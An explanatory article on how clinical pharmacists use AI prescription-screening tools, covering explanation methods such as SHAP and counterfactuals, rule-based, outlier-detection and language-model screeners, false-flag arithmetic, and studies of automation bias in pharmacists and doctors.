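# How Clinical Pharmacists Use AI Prescription-Screening Tools, and Why They Have Little Time to Review the Explanations

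## Prescription screening and AI explanations: the background

Prescription screening means checking that a medicine suits its purpose and the patient before anyone supplies or gives it. In hospitals and clinics, clinical pharmacists do most of this work, reviewing patients' treatment and advising the doctors who prescribe it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, about 66 million of them clinically significant. The estimate covers errors from prescribing through to monitoring, so screening could catch only some of them.

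Pharmacists screen prescriptions with the help of clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals patient-specific advice or warnings. A screening tool of this kind compares the prescription with the patient's record and flags it if it needs human attention. Many such tools apply rules that people wrote, such as a maximum daily dose. Newer ones use machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past records, and often nobody can work out a model's reasoning by reading the program. Developers therefore add an AI explanation, which is information shown with a recommendation to explain why the tool made it.

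### What the pharmacist checks

Screening is most formal in cancer care, where the drugs are toxic even at the correct dose and patients receive them in repeated rounds called cycles. The Scottish Government's *[Revised] Guidance for the Safe Delivery of Systemic Anti Cancer Therapy* (2025) separates the checks for a new course of treatment from those repeated every cycle. At the start, the pharmacist confirms that the prescription is the treatment the cancer team intended, and that it fits the diagnosis (the "indication"), the patient's medical history and their general fitness. Before each cycle, the pharmacist looks for allergies and for interactions with food or other medicines, checks the dose calculations, and compares the blood results with the limits in the treatment protocol. The pharmacist also checks that the dose suits the patient's kidney and liver function.

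Kidney function matters because the kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, and a dose that suits healthy kidneys can build up to a harmful level in failing ones. For carboplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, prescribers put this into the arithmetic with the Calvert formula:

dose (mg) = target exposure × (kidney filtration rate in ml per minute + 25)

With a target of 5, a patient whose kidneys filter 100 ml a minute needs 625 mg, and one whose kidneys filter 50 ml a minute needs 375 mg. An out-of-date kidney result therefore gives the wrong dose even if the arithmetic is correct. The National Cancer Control Programme's *NCIS Guide Pharmacist Verification* (2025) describes a safeguard against this in Ireland's national cancer computer system. If the result used to calculate a dose changes between the doctor's sign-off and the pharmacist's check, an alert lets the pharmacist change the dose.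 The system has no interaction checker, so checking for drug interactions depends on whatever medication history the hospital has recorded.

Chemotherapy slows the bone marrow's production of neutrophils (white cells that fight infection) and platelets (cell fragments that stop bleeding). The European Society of Oncology Pharmacy's *Injectable Cytotoxic Therapy Checklist 2024* includes both counts, along with haemoglobin, liver enzymes, kidney measures and blood salts. A patient whose platelets are already low may bleed dangerously if the next cycle pushes them lower.

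Outside cancer care, the list of checks is more general. CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare programme, tells its hospital inspectors to check that a pharmacist reviews every medication order before the first dose leaves the pharmacy, except in emergencies. The pharmacist checks whether the drug, dose, frequency and route are appropriate, whether the patient already takes something that does the same job, and whether allergies, other illnesses or other medicines rule the drug out. FIP, the International Pharmaceutical Federation, sets the same standard worldwide. It says a hospital pharmacist should review all prescriptions before anyone dispenses or gives the medicine.

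Screening takes place after the doctor signs the prescription and before the pharmacy prepares the drug. If something looks wrong, the pharmacist contacts the prescriber, who can correct the prescription, lower the dose, delay the cycle, order a new blood test, or explain why the prescription should stand. Cancer protocols already include guidance on delays and dose reductions for poor blood results, which probably keeps many of these conversations short. CMS expects the hospital to resolve the concern before dispensing and to keep a written record of the discussion and its outcome.

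Some queries rightly lead to no change in the prescription. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a child with kidney disease whose potassium prescription triggered a high-severity alert because it exceeded the maximum daily dose. The child was losing potassium in urine, and specialists had planned the treatment around that loss. The dose was correct, although the prescription still needed a review and a justification.

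### Screening and medication verification

Medication verification is a different task from prescription screening. It means checking that the medicine in the container is the one on the label. Skills for Health's *PHARM28 Undertake the final accuracy check of dispensed medicines and products*, a UK competence standard, places it after the clinical check and before the medicine goes to the patient. The person doing it compares the product and its label with the prescription to confirm that the medicine, dose, name and quantity are correct.

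Different people may screen a prescription and do its final check. The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, gives the example of a pharmacy where the pharmacist who screened a prescription did not also do the final check. The pharmacy marked each prescription with the names of the people who had screened it, assembled it, checked it for accuracy and handed it out.

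The names for screening and medication verification are easy to confuse, because the Scottish and Irish cancer documents call screening "pharmaceutical verification" or "pharmacist verification", but the tasks themselves are easy to tell apart. Medication verification compares a product with a document, and the answer is usually visible, whereas screening often requires judgement about a patient whom the pharmacist may know only from the record. For example, an infusion bag can pass medication verification because it holds exactly the drug and dose on its label, even though the patient's blood count makes that drug unsafe that day. An AI tool that helps with one task may do little for the other, and the same is true of its explanations.

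### One rejection, explained five ways

*C-XAI*, a Bournemouth University thesis on explanations and trust, based its experiments on a mock screening tool for doctors and pharmacists. The user opens a prescription and sees the patient's profile, a recommendation to accept or reject it, and an explanation. In one example, the tool rejects a prescription because the patient's platelet count is 60, but would have confirmed it if the count were 75 or above. Laboratories usually report platelets in billions per litre of blood, and a healthy adult has roughly 150 to 400. The case is hypothetical, and real limits vary with the treatment.

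That rejection can be explained in more than one way. *Explainable recommendation*, the research protocol for a Bournemouth think-aloud study that used the same screening task, grouped 190 papers on explaining machine-learning models into five types of explanation. The table applies each type to the platelet case. Only the counterfactual wording follows the thesis; the details in the other rows are illustrative.

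| Kind of explanation | What the pharmacist might see |
|---|---|
| Local | Score for rejection: 85%, against an average of 20%. Platelets +50 points, neutrophils +12, liver function +5, general fitness −2. |
| Global | Facts that count most across all prescriptions: neutrophils first, platelets second, kidney function third. |
| Counterfactual | Rejected because the platelet count is 60. At 75 or above, the prescription would have been confirmed. |
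| Example-based | Rejected. A similar past patient, on the same drug with a platelet count of 58, also had the prescription rejected. |
| Confidence display | Reject: 85% certain. |

A local explanation covers one recommendation, often by showing how much each fact about the patient contributed to it. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the numbers shown on the screen. SHAP, which is based on game theory, adds the patient's facts to the calculation one at a time. It measures how much the score changes when a fact such as the platelet count is added, then averages that change over every possible order of adding the facts. The contributions add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average score. Here, 50 + 12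 + 5 − 2 = 65 points, which raises the score from the average of 20% to 85%.

Global explanations describe how the model weighs facts in general. The designer can show a ranking of those facts by weight, or a small decision tree or set of if-then rules that imitates the full model. These explanations help a hospital decide whether to adopt the tool, since a pharmacist would worry about a model that ranked postcode above kidney function. They are much less useful during screening, because the explanation is the same for every patient.

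To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for a small change to the record that would flip the recommendation. The explanation is short and can suggest an action, such as waiting and repeating the blood test. The search can also find changes that nobody can make, and *Explainable recommendation* gives the example of changing the patient's age. There may also be several valid counterfactuals. Perhaps this prescription would also have passed at a lower dose, but the screen shows only the platelet count.

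Example-based explanations show similar past patients, whom the software can find by measuring which stored records are most similar to the new one. The form is familiar to clinicians, who also reason from past cases. Their usefulness depends on how the software defines similarity, because two patients can match on platelet count, age and drug but differ in the one respect that matters. The decision to reject the past patient's prescription may also have been a mistake.

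A confidence display shows how certain the tool is, as a number or chart, but unlike the other kinds of explanation, it gives no reason for the result. *C-XAI* does not include it in its four classes of explanation. A random forest, which is a model made of many decision trees, produces the number by averaging the trees' individual results. The display is appealing because a pharmacist can read it at a glance.

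All five describe the model's behaviour, so none of them is evidence that the platelet count is correct. Platelets sometimes clump in the sample tube, and the laboratory's machine then reports far fewer than the patient has. A false count of 60 would produce exactly the same table as a true one. At best, the explanation shows the pharmacist which number to suspect. To catch the error, the pharmacist has to look outside the explanation, by noticing that last week's count was 210 or by ringing the laboratory.

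### Following the tool and overruling it

Trust calibration means matching trust in a tool to its reliability, so that the pharmacist follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. The advice can be right or wrong, and the pharmacist can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes. In the table below, the tool always advises withholding the chemotherapy. This advice is right if the patient's platelet count really is 60, and wrong if the 60 is a laboratory error.

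| | Pharmacist follows the advice | Pharmacist rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Good decision: treatment waits until the count recovers | Under-reliance: the patient has chemotherapy at a real risk of bleeding |
| **Advice wrong** | Over-reliance: the patient misses a cycle for no reason | Good decision: the pharmacist catches the tool's error and treatment goes ahead |

Over-reliance means following a tool's advice when that advice is wrong. The rate at which pharmacists agree with a tool doesn't measure over-reliance, because it combines agreement with correct advice and agreement with wrong advice. Researchers have to identify the wrong advice and count how often people followed or rejected it.

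Catching more of a tool's errors may also do little to improve decisions overall, because a pharmacist who questions more flags may reject more of the correct ones. Suppose a tool raises 200 flags and 180 are right. A pharmacist who follows every flag makes 180 good decisions. A more sceptical colleague rejects 10 of the 20 wrong flags but also 9 of the 180 right ones, and so makes 181 good decisions for much more work. These totals leave out the harm to patients, which is rarely the same for the two kinds of mistake. An explanation is useful if it makes people more sceptical of wrong advice in particular. If it makes them more sceptical or more trusting of all advice, it mostly swaps one kind of mistake for the other.

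Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice, or its absence, replace one's own checking. The Pharmaceutical Journal warns that staff may take the lack of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is safe. If the tool misses a dangerous prescription, staff may have no explanation to read and nothing to prompt a second look.

Where an explanation does appear, the hope is that fewer cases will fall in the over-reliance cell. Designers have often assumed, as *Explainable recommendation* puts it, that people would "engage cognitively" with explanations and use them in the decision. In prescription screening, this means assuming that a busy professional will read the explanation and so catch the tool's errors. In the case of the false platelet count, while other prescriptions wait, the pharmacist would have to open the explanation, see that the rejection depends on a single blood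 result, doubt that result, look up the earlier counts, ask for a repeat test and overrule the tool.

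## How screening tools decide which prescriptions to flag

A screening tool compares each prescription with a standard, and tools differ mainly in where that standard comes from. People can write it as rules. Software can infer it from the doses a hospital usually gives, or from the prescriptions its pharmacists have corrected. A language model can work from text, such as the patient's notes and the drug's official label. The source affects which errors the tool misses and what reasons it can show the pharmacist.

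### Fixed rules

A rule-based tool takes coded entries from the patient's record, such as drugs, diagnoses and blood results, and tests whether they meet a set of conditions. Skalafouris, Blanc and colleagues (2022), in *Development and retrospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system*, give an example from PharmaCheck, a tool that the pharmacy at Geneva University Hospitals built for its own pharmacists. Opioids cause constipation, so the rule raises an alert when three things are true at once:

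- the patient has a prescription for an opioid such as morphine or methadone
- the patient has no prescription for a laxative
- the record shows no stools in the last 24 hours

The computer's task is simple, and most of the work is in writing the rules. In Geneva, a panel of four experts had already reviewed the treatment of 315 patients and found 909 drug-related problems. Skalafouris and colleagues needed only 366 rules to cover 700 of these, since some problems occurred in several patients. The other 209 involved home medicines that the hospital had not continued. The record did not list home medicines in coded form, so no rule could detect these problems.

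On the same 315 patients, the tool found 540 of the 700 problems (77%), but only 13.3% of its 4,051 alerts matched a problem the panel had found. The median rule had a specificity of 99.7%, meaning it raised no alert in 99.7% of problem-free cases. False alerts still came to about 11 per patient, because every patient goes through all 366 rules and some rules were much less specific than the median. One rule raised 189 false alerts.

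The researchers acknowledge that some of those "false" alerts may have been real problems that the panel missed. But they tested the rules on the same patients whose problems had inspired them, so the detection rate would probably be lower in new patients.

### Outlier detection

An outlier detector flags unusual prescriptions, so no one has to define a wrong dose first. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes the general approach, in which software uses past records to model what is likely in a given context, then flags a new prescription if it is very unlikely in that context.

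Dos Santos (2021), in *Applying Machine Learning to Electronic Health Records*, sets out one such algorithm in full. DDC-Outlier (short for Density-Distance-Centrality) handles each drug product separately and uses only the dose and the number of doses a day. It works as follows:

1. Count how often the hospital has prescribed each combination of dose and frequency, such as 200 mg of the antiviral aciclovir three times a day.
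2. Treat each combination as a point in a network, and link the points with weights that measure how similar they are.
3. Give each point a centrality score, using a weighted version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages.
4. Calculate the average score for that drug, and mark the combinations that fall below it as outliers. An adjustable setting can move this threshold.

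The PageRank step uses this formula, where the sum runs over all the neighbours of a combination:

score of a combination = sum of (link weight × neighbour's score ÷ neighbour's number of links)

Each score depends on the others, so the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stabilize. The algorithm gives extra weight to combinations of dose and frequency that doctors prescribe often, so a common combination that resembles other common ones scores high, and a rare, isolated one scores low. For aciclovir, the outliers were 800 mg six times a day and 200 mg once a day.

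Dos Santos tested the algorithm on 563,171 prescribed medicines, covering 51 drugs, from a public hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. A dose counted as an error if it fell outside the limits in two drug references. Averaged across the drugs, the best version caught 90% of the wrong doses (its recall), and 61% of its flags were right (its precision). However, dos Santos chose the threshold for each drug that worked best on these data, which a hospital could do only if it already knew which doses were wrong. Estimating the threshold from each drug's dose statistics made the results much worse.

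The algorithm became the basis of NoHarm.ai, a non-profit service that dos Santos founded with his sister, a clinical pharmacist. NoHarm turns the algorithm's result into a score from 0 for a common prescription to 3 for the most abnormal. At Santa Casa, a 1,200-bed hospital complex in Porto Alegre, pharmacists could overwrite the scores and changed about 11% of 3,472 scores. Dos Santos counted every unchanged score as correct, but a busy pharmacist may leave a wrong score unchanged. He suspected this had happened with the children's prescriptions, where pharmacists changed only 3.5% of scores. They changed nearly half of the top scores for newborns, but there were only 31 such scores.

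DDC-Outlier works best for tablets that doctors prescribe in a few standard doses. Doctors prescribe liquids and weight-based drugs in so many different doses that almost every dose is rare. NoHarm therefore lets pharmacists group doses into ranges or mark a drug as weight-based.

The service has since grown beyond Porto Alegre. Taylor (2026), in *First, Do NoHarm*, reports that it reviews around 5 million prescriptions a month for some 200 hospitals and 300 clinics, and learns what is usual from a year of each site's prescriptions. A second model uses test results, diagnoses and clinical notes to pick out high-risk patients. Taylor also reports that prescription errors at one public hospital fell from 13% to 0.3% after it adopted NoHarm, but doesn't explain how the hospital counted them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advertises a 98% reduction in medication errors with NoHarm.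 That matches the fall at the public hospital, so the advertised figure may come from that one site.

An unusual prescription can be right, like the high potassium dose for the child with kidney disease. The algorithm can also miss errors that are common. If a hospital's doctors routinely prescribe too little of a drug, it treats the low dose as normal. Wongyikul, Thongyot and colleagues (2021), in *High alert drugs screening using gradient boosting classifier*, trained a model on age, sex and diagnosis codes to predict which hospital visits would involve a high-risk drug. They report that it identified over 98% of mismatches between drug and diagnosis. But they defined a mismatch partly by how often patients with the same diagnosis received such drugs, so prescribing habits shaped both the training data and the answers used to judge the model.

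Adding patient data removes some of these mistakes. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, built a separate model for each of 21 drugs at Kyushu University Hospital in Japan. Each model draws a boundary around the great majority of past combinations of age, weight and dose, and flags anything outside it. The models caught 27 of 31 real dosing errors that pharmacists had corrected in 2019. One of the four they missed was a 13-year-old's prescription for 0.25 mg a day of the diuretic furosemide, about 2% of the minimum dose.

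Looking at all of a patient's drugs together may also help. In *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions of a machine learning model*, Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020) asked 25 pharmacists in Montréal to rate 12,471 single orders and 1,356 complete drug profiles as typical or atypical. Their outlier model performed poorly on the single orders but satisfactorily on the profiles. A model that ignores the rest of the profile can make obvious mistakes. For example, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes how the software may report a missing drug even though the doctor has prescribed an alternative.

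MedAware, a commercial Israeli system, models which patients usually receive each drug and in what circumstances. It flags unusual doses, overlapping drugs, drugs that don't fit the diagnosis, and problems that develop over time. Nagata and colleagues summarise a trial by Segal and colleagues in which MedAware analysed 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts (0.4%). Doctors stopped or changed 135 of the flagged prescriptions, or 48% of the alerts, although *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* gives the share as 43%. These figures cover only the prescriptions that MedAware flagged, so they don't show how many errors it missed. The published report doesn't disclose the machine-learning method, probably for commercial reasons.

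MedAware seems to find problems that rules miss. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, where the existing system would not have generated 68.2% of 10,668 MedAware alerts. Reviewers checked a sample of alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% of them clinically valid.

MedGuard, a machine-learning system that suggests missing diagnoses, raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and users accepted 56.55% of the alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* explains that accepting an alert could mean correcting the prescription or just adding the missing diagnosis to the record without changing the drug.

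### Models trained on pharmacists' past interventions

If a hospital's pharmacists record each prescription they query or correct, developers can train a model to predict these interventions. Each past prescription becomes a training example, with the patient's details as the input and a label of 1 if a pharmacist intervened or 0 if not. Many of these models use gradient boosting, in which the software builds a small decision tree, then a second tree to correct the first one's errors, often continuing for hundreds of trees. The model estimates the probability that a pharmacist would intervene, and the tool flags prescriptions whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

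A screening tool can also combine rules with a trained model. In Paris, Corny and colleagues (2020) gave a boosted-tree model the alerts from a set of rules, along with patient data such as age, weight and sex. The model could then give less weight to rules that pharmacists usually ignored. Nagata and colleagues report that this raised the F-measure, which combines recall and precision, from 0.61 for a conventional system to 0.74.

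A system for anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) in Seoul combines the two differently. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, run the rules and the model side by side, then merge the results:

- if any rule fires, the score is 1
- if no rule fires, the score is the model's predicted probability

There are 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug interactions. The developers trained the model mainly on 75,200 anticoagulant prescriptions from 2020, of which 812 had needed a pharmacist's intervention.

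This way of merging is easy to understand, but it loses information about priority. In the first validation, 67 of the 88 alerts came from rules, so all 67 had the same top score. A drug the patient must not have would rank the same as an interaction that only calls for caution. Interaction alerts were the most common rule-based alerts, yet few led to an intervention.

The system can also check a dose against the limits for the wrong disease. The right dose of some anticoagulants depends on the reason for treatment, which the system has to infer from the patient's diagnoses and the prescribing department. Its inference matched the documented reason for 252 of 284 prescriptions (89%), so it could have applied the wrong limits to the other 32.

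To test the system, at least two pharmacists independently reviewed all 466 anticoagulant prescriptions from two days in 2024. They found 12 errors, all of which the system had flagged. It also missed no errors at two other hospitals. But because the first test included only 12 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 73.5%, so these results alone can't rule out that the system misses one error in four.

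The main weakness of this method is that the labels record what pharmacists did, which wasn't always correct. If pharmacists never noticed a certain kind of error, prescriptions containing it are labelled as correct in the training data. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, mentions a model that predicted which orders staff would cancel, although only about 70% of cancelled orders were real errors. Pharmacists at different hospitals also intervene for different reasons, so a model trained at one hospital may need adjusting at another.

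Gaps in the record can also affect which prescriptions a tool flags. At one of the outside hospitals, the Seoul model raised a larger share of the alerts, and Jeong and colleagues think this was because more laboratory results were missing. A missing result can be important, since patients on anticoagulants need regular blood tests. But the pharmacist should be able to tell whether the tool has flagged an abnormal result or a missing one.

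### Language models

Much of the information a pharmacist needs is in free text, such as a note that the patient stopped a drug last week. The Seoul system could not use notes or surgical reports, but a large language model takes text as input. The software typically puts the prescription, notes and test results into one prompt, and may add relevant passages from the drug's official label. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps to produce a written answer, for example that the dose is too high for the patient's kidney function.

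The model typically fails by giving a wrong answer in confident language. It may miss a line in a long record, or give a dose limit that is not in the label. Including the label in the input makes invented limits less likely, but the model can still apply the wrong passage, such as the adult dose for a child. Small changes in the wording of the notes can also change the answer.

Research on screening prescriptions with language models is at an early stage. Hêche and colleagues found 22 studies published up to April 2025. Only one used a language model, and it worked from written clinical scenarios. Tests on real prescriptions have been small, including one that used 213. Hospitals are already using the method, however. AWS reports that NoHarm uses generative AI and processes 400,000 clinical notes a day. In one case AWS describes, a newborn almost received ten times the prescribed dose of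 morphine before NoHarm flagged the error and a pharmacist stepped in. An outlier detector might well have caught that error too, because a tenfold dose stands out even without the notes.

### Why most flags can be false

When errors are rare, even an accurate tool can raise mostly false flags. In the Seoul data, 12 of the 466 prescriptions were wrong and 454 were right. The system flagged all 12 wrong prescriptions (100% sensitivity) and left 83.3% of the right ones unflagged (its specificity), so it raised about 76 false flags along with the 12 correct ones.

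- Correct flags: 12 × 1.00 = 12
- False flags: 454 × (1 − 0.833) = 76
- Share of flags that were correct: 12 ÷ (12 + 76) = 13.6%

The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × error rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × error rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)]

About six in seven flags were false, although the system missed no errors. For half the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to rise to 97.4%. The share of correct flags depends just as much on the prescription error rate. At one of the outside hospitals the specificity was only 74.2%, yet 26.5% of flags were correct, because 8.5% of prescriptions there were wrong, compared with 2.6% at the first hospital. A hospital therefore needs to know its own error rate before it can use another hospital's results to estimate how many false flags its pharmacists will face.

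"False" may be too harsh a word for some of these flags. Reviewers at the first hospital considered most of them useful because they led to a closer look or a written reason for continuing the treatment. At the outside hospital with more errors, reviewers rated 82 alerts as useful and 82 as needing an intervention, so they apparently did not count an alert as useful if the closer look changed nothing. This judgement can vary considerably, even among pharmacists who trained together on the criteria.

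The same arithmetic makes some published results look less impressive. Nagata and colleagues report a precision of 98.6% for overdoses they created by doubling the maximum dose. Half of the prescriptions in that test were errors. In the hospital's real records, dosing error rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.44%, depending on the drug. If the models caught overdoses and raised false alarms at the same rates in practice, roughly a quarter of the flags would be correct at the highest error rate, and fewer than 1% at the lowest.

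Many studies summarise accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prescription gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Hêche and colleagues found typical values between 0.71 and 0.92. The measure doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a tool with a high AUROC can still produce many false flags.

More than half of the review's 22 studies took place at a single hospital, and few tested a model at another hospital or on new patients as they arrived. Outlier detectors often had precision above 75%, but researchers did not systematically measure how many errors the tools missed. One prospective deployment reported lower costs and shorter hospital stays. The Seoul study is better than most because it includes two outside hospitals, but each validation period lasted one to five days, and Jeong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients came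 to harm.

### Which explanations come free

Each method produces some information that a designer can show as an explanation without extra computation.

| Method | Explanation at no extra cost | What the pharmacist still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The rule that fired and the facts that met its conditions | Whether the rule matters for this patient |
| Outlier detection | The distance from usual doses, or how often the hospital has used this one | Whether the unusual dose is wrong |
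| Model trained on interventions | The probability that a pharmacist would intervene | Which facts raised the probability |
| Language model | A written rationale | Whether the rationale is the real reason for the flag |

A rule gives the clearest explanation, since its conditions are the whole cause of the alert. Simple outlier detection is almost as clear. One NoHarm screen lists each dose and frequency of a drug with the number of times the hospital has prescribed it, so a pharmacist can see that a dose is rare. Alerts become harder to explain as the model uses more facts. The Kyushu models produce a distance from the boundary that combines age, weight and dose. The pharmacist can't tell from the distance alone whether the dose is too high or too low, or whether the patient is just unusually heavy.

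The Seoul system explains a rule-based alert by recording the rule that the prescription broke, but for an alert from the model it records only the predicted probability. To show which facts raised that probability, a designer has to add a separate technique such as SHAP.

Suppose a model uses only two facts, kidney function and the dose of an anticoagulant, and gives the average prescription a risk score of 10%. This patient has poor kidneys and a full dose. SHAP needs the score for every combination of known facts. Where it leaves a fact out, the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The numbers here are invented:

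| Facts included | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Poor kidney function only | 30% |
| Full dose only | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

If the software adds kidney function first, the score rises by 20 points, and adding the dose then raises it by another 40. In the opposite order, the dose adds 10 points and kidney function adds 50. SHAP averages the two orders:

- Kidney function: (20 + 50) ÷ 2 = 35 points
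- Dose: (40 + 10) ÷ 2 = 25 points

These two contributions and the starting 10% add up to the final score of 70%. Separately, the two facts would add only 20 and 10 points. The other 30 points come from having a full dose and poor kidneys at the same time, and SHAP splits them equally between the two facts. The pharmacist sees only the two contributions and has to know from training that the danger lies in the combination.

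The number of possible orders grows from two for two facts to about 356 trillion for 17, the most facts that Hêche and colleagues found in models using structured records. For tree models, software can calculate the same averages without trying every order.

SHAP also has to be applied to the calculation that produced the flag. If a designer added it to the Seoul model, it would show how much each input contributed to the model's probability, but the system replaces that probability with 1 whenever a prescription triggers a rule. The SHAP values could then highlight the patient's age when a drug interaction caused the alert.

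A language model's rationale needs no such technique and is much easier to read, but its connection to the flag is less certain. The model writes the rationale like the rest of its answer, by selecting likely next tokens. If the flag comes first, the model writes a rationale that fits it, and no step checks that rationale against the calculation behind the flag. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the flag, but so can anything in the prompt, including details the reasoning leaves out.

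A model might flag a chemotherapy prescription because the patient's notes resemble those of others whose treatment doctors delayed, but then give a low platelet count as the reason. The low count may be a good reason to wait, but the model might have flagged the prescription even if the count were normal. A developer can test this by changing the count from a low 60 to a normal 200 and running the prescription again. If the flag remains, it did not depend on the platelet count. A pharmacist usually sees only the original answer, which can be worded identically whether or not the stated reason caused the flag.

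## What changes when the tool sorts prescriptions first

A hospital has to decide what happens to the prescriptions a tool flags and to those it doesn't. The same software could be used in any of three ways. It can provide advice on every prescription while a pharmacist still opens each one. It can rank the queue so that the pharmacist starts with the riskiest prescriptions. Or it can clear some prescriptions for dispensing without a pharmacist screening them.

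| Arrangement | What the pharmacist sees | Errors a person can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| The tool advises on everything | Every prescription, some with flags | False flags, and missed errors if the pharmacist still checks unflagged prescriptions |
| The tool ranks the queue | As much of the queue as time allows | The same, down to the point where the pharmacist stops |
| The tool clears prescriptions | Only the prescriptions it has not cleared | False flags; a missed error surfaces later, if at all |

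The number of errors that the tool and the pharmacist catch together has two parts:

errors caught = (errors flagged × share of those flags the pharmacist accepts) + (errors not flagged × share the pharmacist finds anyway)

Explanations mostly affect the first part, because unflagged prescriptions usually have none. When the tool clears prescriptions, the second part is zero.

### Advice on every prescription

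*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the first arrangement at a teaching hospital in China. The researchers installed Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-source language model from Alibaba, on the hospital's own server to keep patient data inside its network. For each drug in a prescription, the software looked up the official package insert in a database of 583 entries and copied the relevant text into the prompt. The model then described any problem it found, with the supporting evidence and a recommended action.

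The researchers randomly sampled 213 outpatient prescriptions from October and November 2025 and split them into two batches. Two pharmacists with one to two years' experience each reviewed one batch alone and the other with the tool, two weeks apart. Two senior pharmacists, who saw none of the results, independently judged which prescriptions were wrong, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled their disagreements. Together they found 62 wrong prescriptions.

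| | Pharmacist alone | Tool alone | Pharmacist with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prescriptions caught, of 62 | 34 (55%) | 62 (100%) | 61 (98%) |
| Right prescriptions passed, of 151 | 142 (94%) | 136 (90%) | 146 (97%) |
| Correct decisions, of 213 | 176 (82.6%) | 198 (93.0%) | 207 (97.2%) |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | | 1.12 minutes |

Total review time fell from 496 minutes to 239. These times exclude the 15 to 30 seconds the model took per prescription, because the researchers ran it on the whole batch beforehand.

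Most of the gain in accuracy came from the tool. It flagged 77 prescriptions, 15 of them wrongly. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the 15 false flags and one correct flag, so their judgement led to nine more correct decisions than accepting every flag would have. That contribution is useful, and explanations could plausibly support it, since each flag came with text from the package insert.

No pharmacist reviewed the same prescription in both conditions, so familiarity with the prescriptions can't explain the gain. Order probably can't explain it either, because the design counterbalanced the two conditions and any benefit from practice should have helped the unaided reviews about as much as the aided ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a pharmacist who used the tool first may have learned from it and then done better alone, which would make the measured gain too small. Working alone,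 the two pharmacists agreed with the senior panel on 84% and 81% of their prescriptions, so one weak reviewer doesn't account for the lower unaided results.

Still, only two pharmacists took part. The statistical tests treat the 213 prescriptions as the sample, so they show little about how much results would vary among pharmacists. Experienced staff would presumably catch more than 55% of errors alone, so they have less to gain from the tool. The two pharmacists also knew when they had the tool, and they were auditing past prescriptions with no patient waiting.

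The errors were also limited in kind. Of the 67 errors in the 62 prescriptions, 51 were drugs that did not fit the recorded diagnosis, 11 were wrong doses and five were duplicate treatments. The sample contained no significant drug interactions. The tool had no access to allergies, earlier medicines or kidney function, so it could not have caught a dose that was wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

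The model was also least reliable on interactions. Without the package inserts, it made a false statement about 42 of the 213 prescriptions, such as an invented interaction or a wrong dose. With the inserts, the number fell to 10, eight of which concerned interactions. The reviewers who counted these statements looked only at the problems the model reported, so nobody checked whether its justifications for passing prescriptions were true.

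The tool flagged all 62 wrong prescriptions, so the study can't show how well the pharmacists would have caught errors it missed. With the tool, they rejected 66 prescriptions, all of which it had flagged. Review was faster with the tool for all 213 prescriptions, including the 136 it had not flagged. Part of the time saved must come from no longer having to look up package inserts, but some may come from checking unflagged prescriptions less closely. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may come to rely on the alerts, and they recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

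*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar crossover study with a cloud-based model. According to Liu and colleagues, a person and a model together again caught more medication errors than either did alone.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

Researchers have to make a tool fail on purpose to see how people respond. Experiments on automation bias separate commission errors (following wrong advice) from omission errors (missing a problem that the tool did not flag).

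*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reports an experiment on wrong advice, which was also published as a journal paper in 2014. Twenty-six British general practitioners each worked through 20 written cases. For each case, they chose a prescription, saw a simulated tool's advice, and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases (156 of 520).

Overall, the tool raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. Doctors corrected a wrong answer in 68 cases and abandoned a right one in 27. Goddard reports the 27 as 17% of all 156 cases of wrong advice, a total that includes cases where the doctor had no right answer to abandon. If doctors started out right in about half of the 156 cases, as they did overall, they abandoned roughly a third of their right answers after wrong advice.

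Distrusting the tool only partly protected doctors from error. Four doctors called it unreliable afterwards, but two of them had still switched from a right answer to a wrong one at least once. When Goddard asked what mattered in the design of such tools, doctors most often said the tool should give a rationale. Goddard had emailed 3,005 doctors to recruit participants, but few finished the study, so those who did may not be typical. The low response also forced her to drop a planned test of time pressure.

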